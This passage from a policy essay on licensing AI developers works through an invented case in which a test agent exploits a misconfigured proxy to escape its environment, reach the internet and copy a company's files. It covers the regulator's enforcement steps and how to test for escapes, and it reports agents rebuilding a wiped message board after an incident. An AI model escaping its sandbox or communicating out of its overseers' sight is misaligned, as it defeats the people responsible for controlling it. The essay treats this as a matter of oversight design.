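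| Severe | The developer falsifies records or secretly resumes work that the agency has stopped | Immediate order, and possibly suspension of the license |

The lowest grade would be worth keeping because, as Khlaaf argues, small failures can combine. The scale would be guesswork at first, and the agency could use the record of minor faults to adjust it.

### An imagined case: an agent leaves its test environment

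Suppose Congress has created an AI licensing agency with powers like the NRC's, and an imaginary developer, Calder AI, holds a license. A dagger (†) marks every invented number.

On day 0, Calder is testing a new model's hacking skills. An agent finds a badly configured proxy, a server that passes on network traffic, and uses it to reach the internet and copy files from a software company. Calder notices after 50† minutes, stops the test and calls the agency the same day. An older Calder model continues to serve 40 million† users.

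The agency grades the violation as moderate. Nobody knows yet what else the agents did, and Calder is cooperating, so the agency sends a letter, which is quicker than an order, on day 3†.

| What Calder promises | What closes the item |
|---|---|
| Keep every run in the affected test environment stopped | The agency approves a restart in writing |
| Copy the logs, network records and weights to storage that the agents and the test team cannot change | Inspectors confirm that the copy is complete |
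| Search the last 120† days of test records for other escapes | Inspectors check 2,000† records and find no escape that Calder missed |
| List every copy of the model and every place where it can run | The list matches access logs and data center records |
| Fix the proxy and let outside experts attack the environment for 14† days | The experts find no way out, or Calder closes each one and they fail on a second attempt |
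| Let only identified customers use the public model's tools for acting on other systems | Tests give no sign that the public model attempts similar escapes |

The last promise lets most people keep using the public model. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates limiting access to identified, authorized customers as something companies can already do. In the letter, the agency also warns Calder that it will consider an order if another agent escapes, if anyone alters the records, if Calder restarts without approval, or if inspectors find the same danger elsewhere in the company.

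On day 21†, an inspector learns that Calder has started training a successor model in a different environment. Calder has not broken its promise, which covered only the environment where the escape happened. But the new environment uses the old proxy settings, and an engineer swears that nobody has tested them. The settings and the engineer's statement are adequate evidence of a hazard. The agency needs no violation, just as the NRC needs none under section 2.202, and it issues an immediately effective order on day 22† with these terms:

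- The order covers the whole company, including successor models, copies and work by contractors.
- Calder must stop every run in which a model can use tools to reach an outside network. It must cut off the agents' access, cancel their passwords and scheduled tasks, and save the records.
- Other training and the restricted public service may continue. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar concern, Perez notes, since a developer would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.
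- An assessor whom the agency approves and an industry fund pays will report to the agency and Calder at the same time. The assessor stays for 18† months or two† new models, whichever takes longer.
- If Calder challenges the order's immediate effect, a presiding officer must rule within 10† days, and the head of the agency must review the ruling within five† more.
- The agency must answer a complete restart request within 20† days and publish its reasons.

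Calder would restart in the stages that *ARC-2* describes. At first, its staff would have to approve each action by its agents that reached an outside system. The agents could then act without approval for 30† days under constant supervision, and the assessor would audit the cause of the escape and the repair.

The agency would also need evidence that agents can't escape the new environment, and a test with no escapes is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the outside experts run 300† independent escape attempts and all of them fail. The true escape rate could still be about 1 percent, because even at that rate the test would have roughly a 5 percent chance of producing no escapes (0.99 to the power of 300†). If Calder runs 100,000† agents a month under similar conditions, a 1 percent rate would mean about 1,000† escapes a month. A model might also behave better if it recognizes the test.

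Passing that test alone should therefore not end the order. Inspectors could also stage 40† escapes without warning and require Calder to catch and stop every one within 15† minutes. They could compare Calder's list of runs with data center records for three† months. The agency would lift the restrictions on network tools once Calder had passed these checks and the assessor's audit. The assessor would stay until the end of the term, because the next model might escape in a way that this one did not.

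Calder's rivals would keep working in the meantime. The agency could not use evidence about Calder to pause them, but it could describe the proxy fault to every licensee and demand sworn answers within seven† days about whether they had it too. This would not make up for Calder's lost time, but it would make its rivals do some of the same checks.

The case is easier than a real one might be, because Calder notices the escape and calls at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After the company wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. An agency that relied on the developer to call would have heard nothing for about two months, so it would need inspectors who read the network records themselves.
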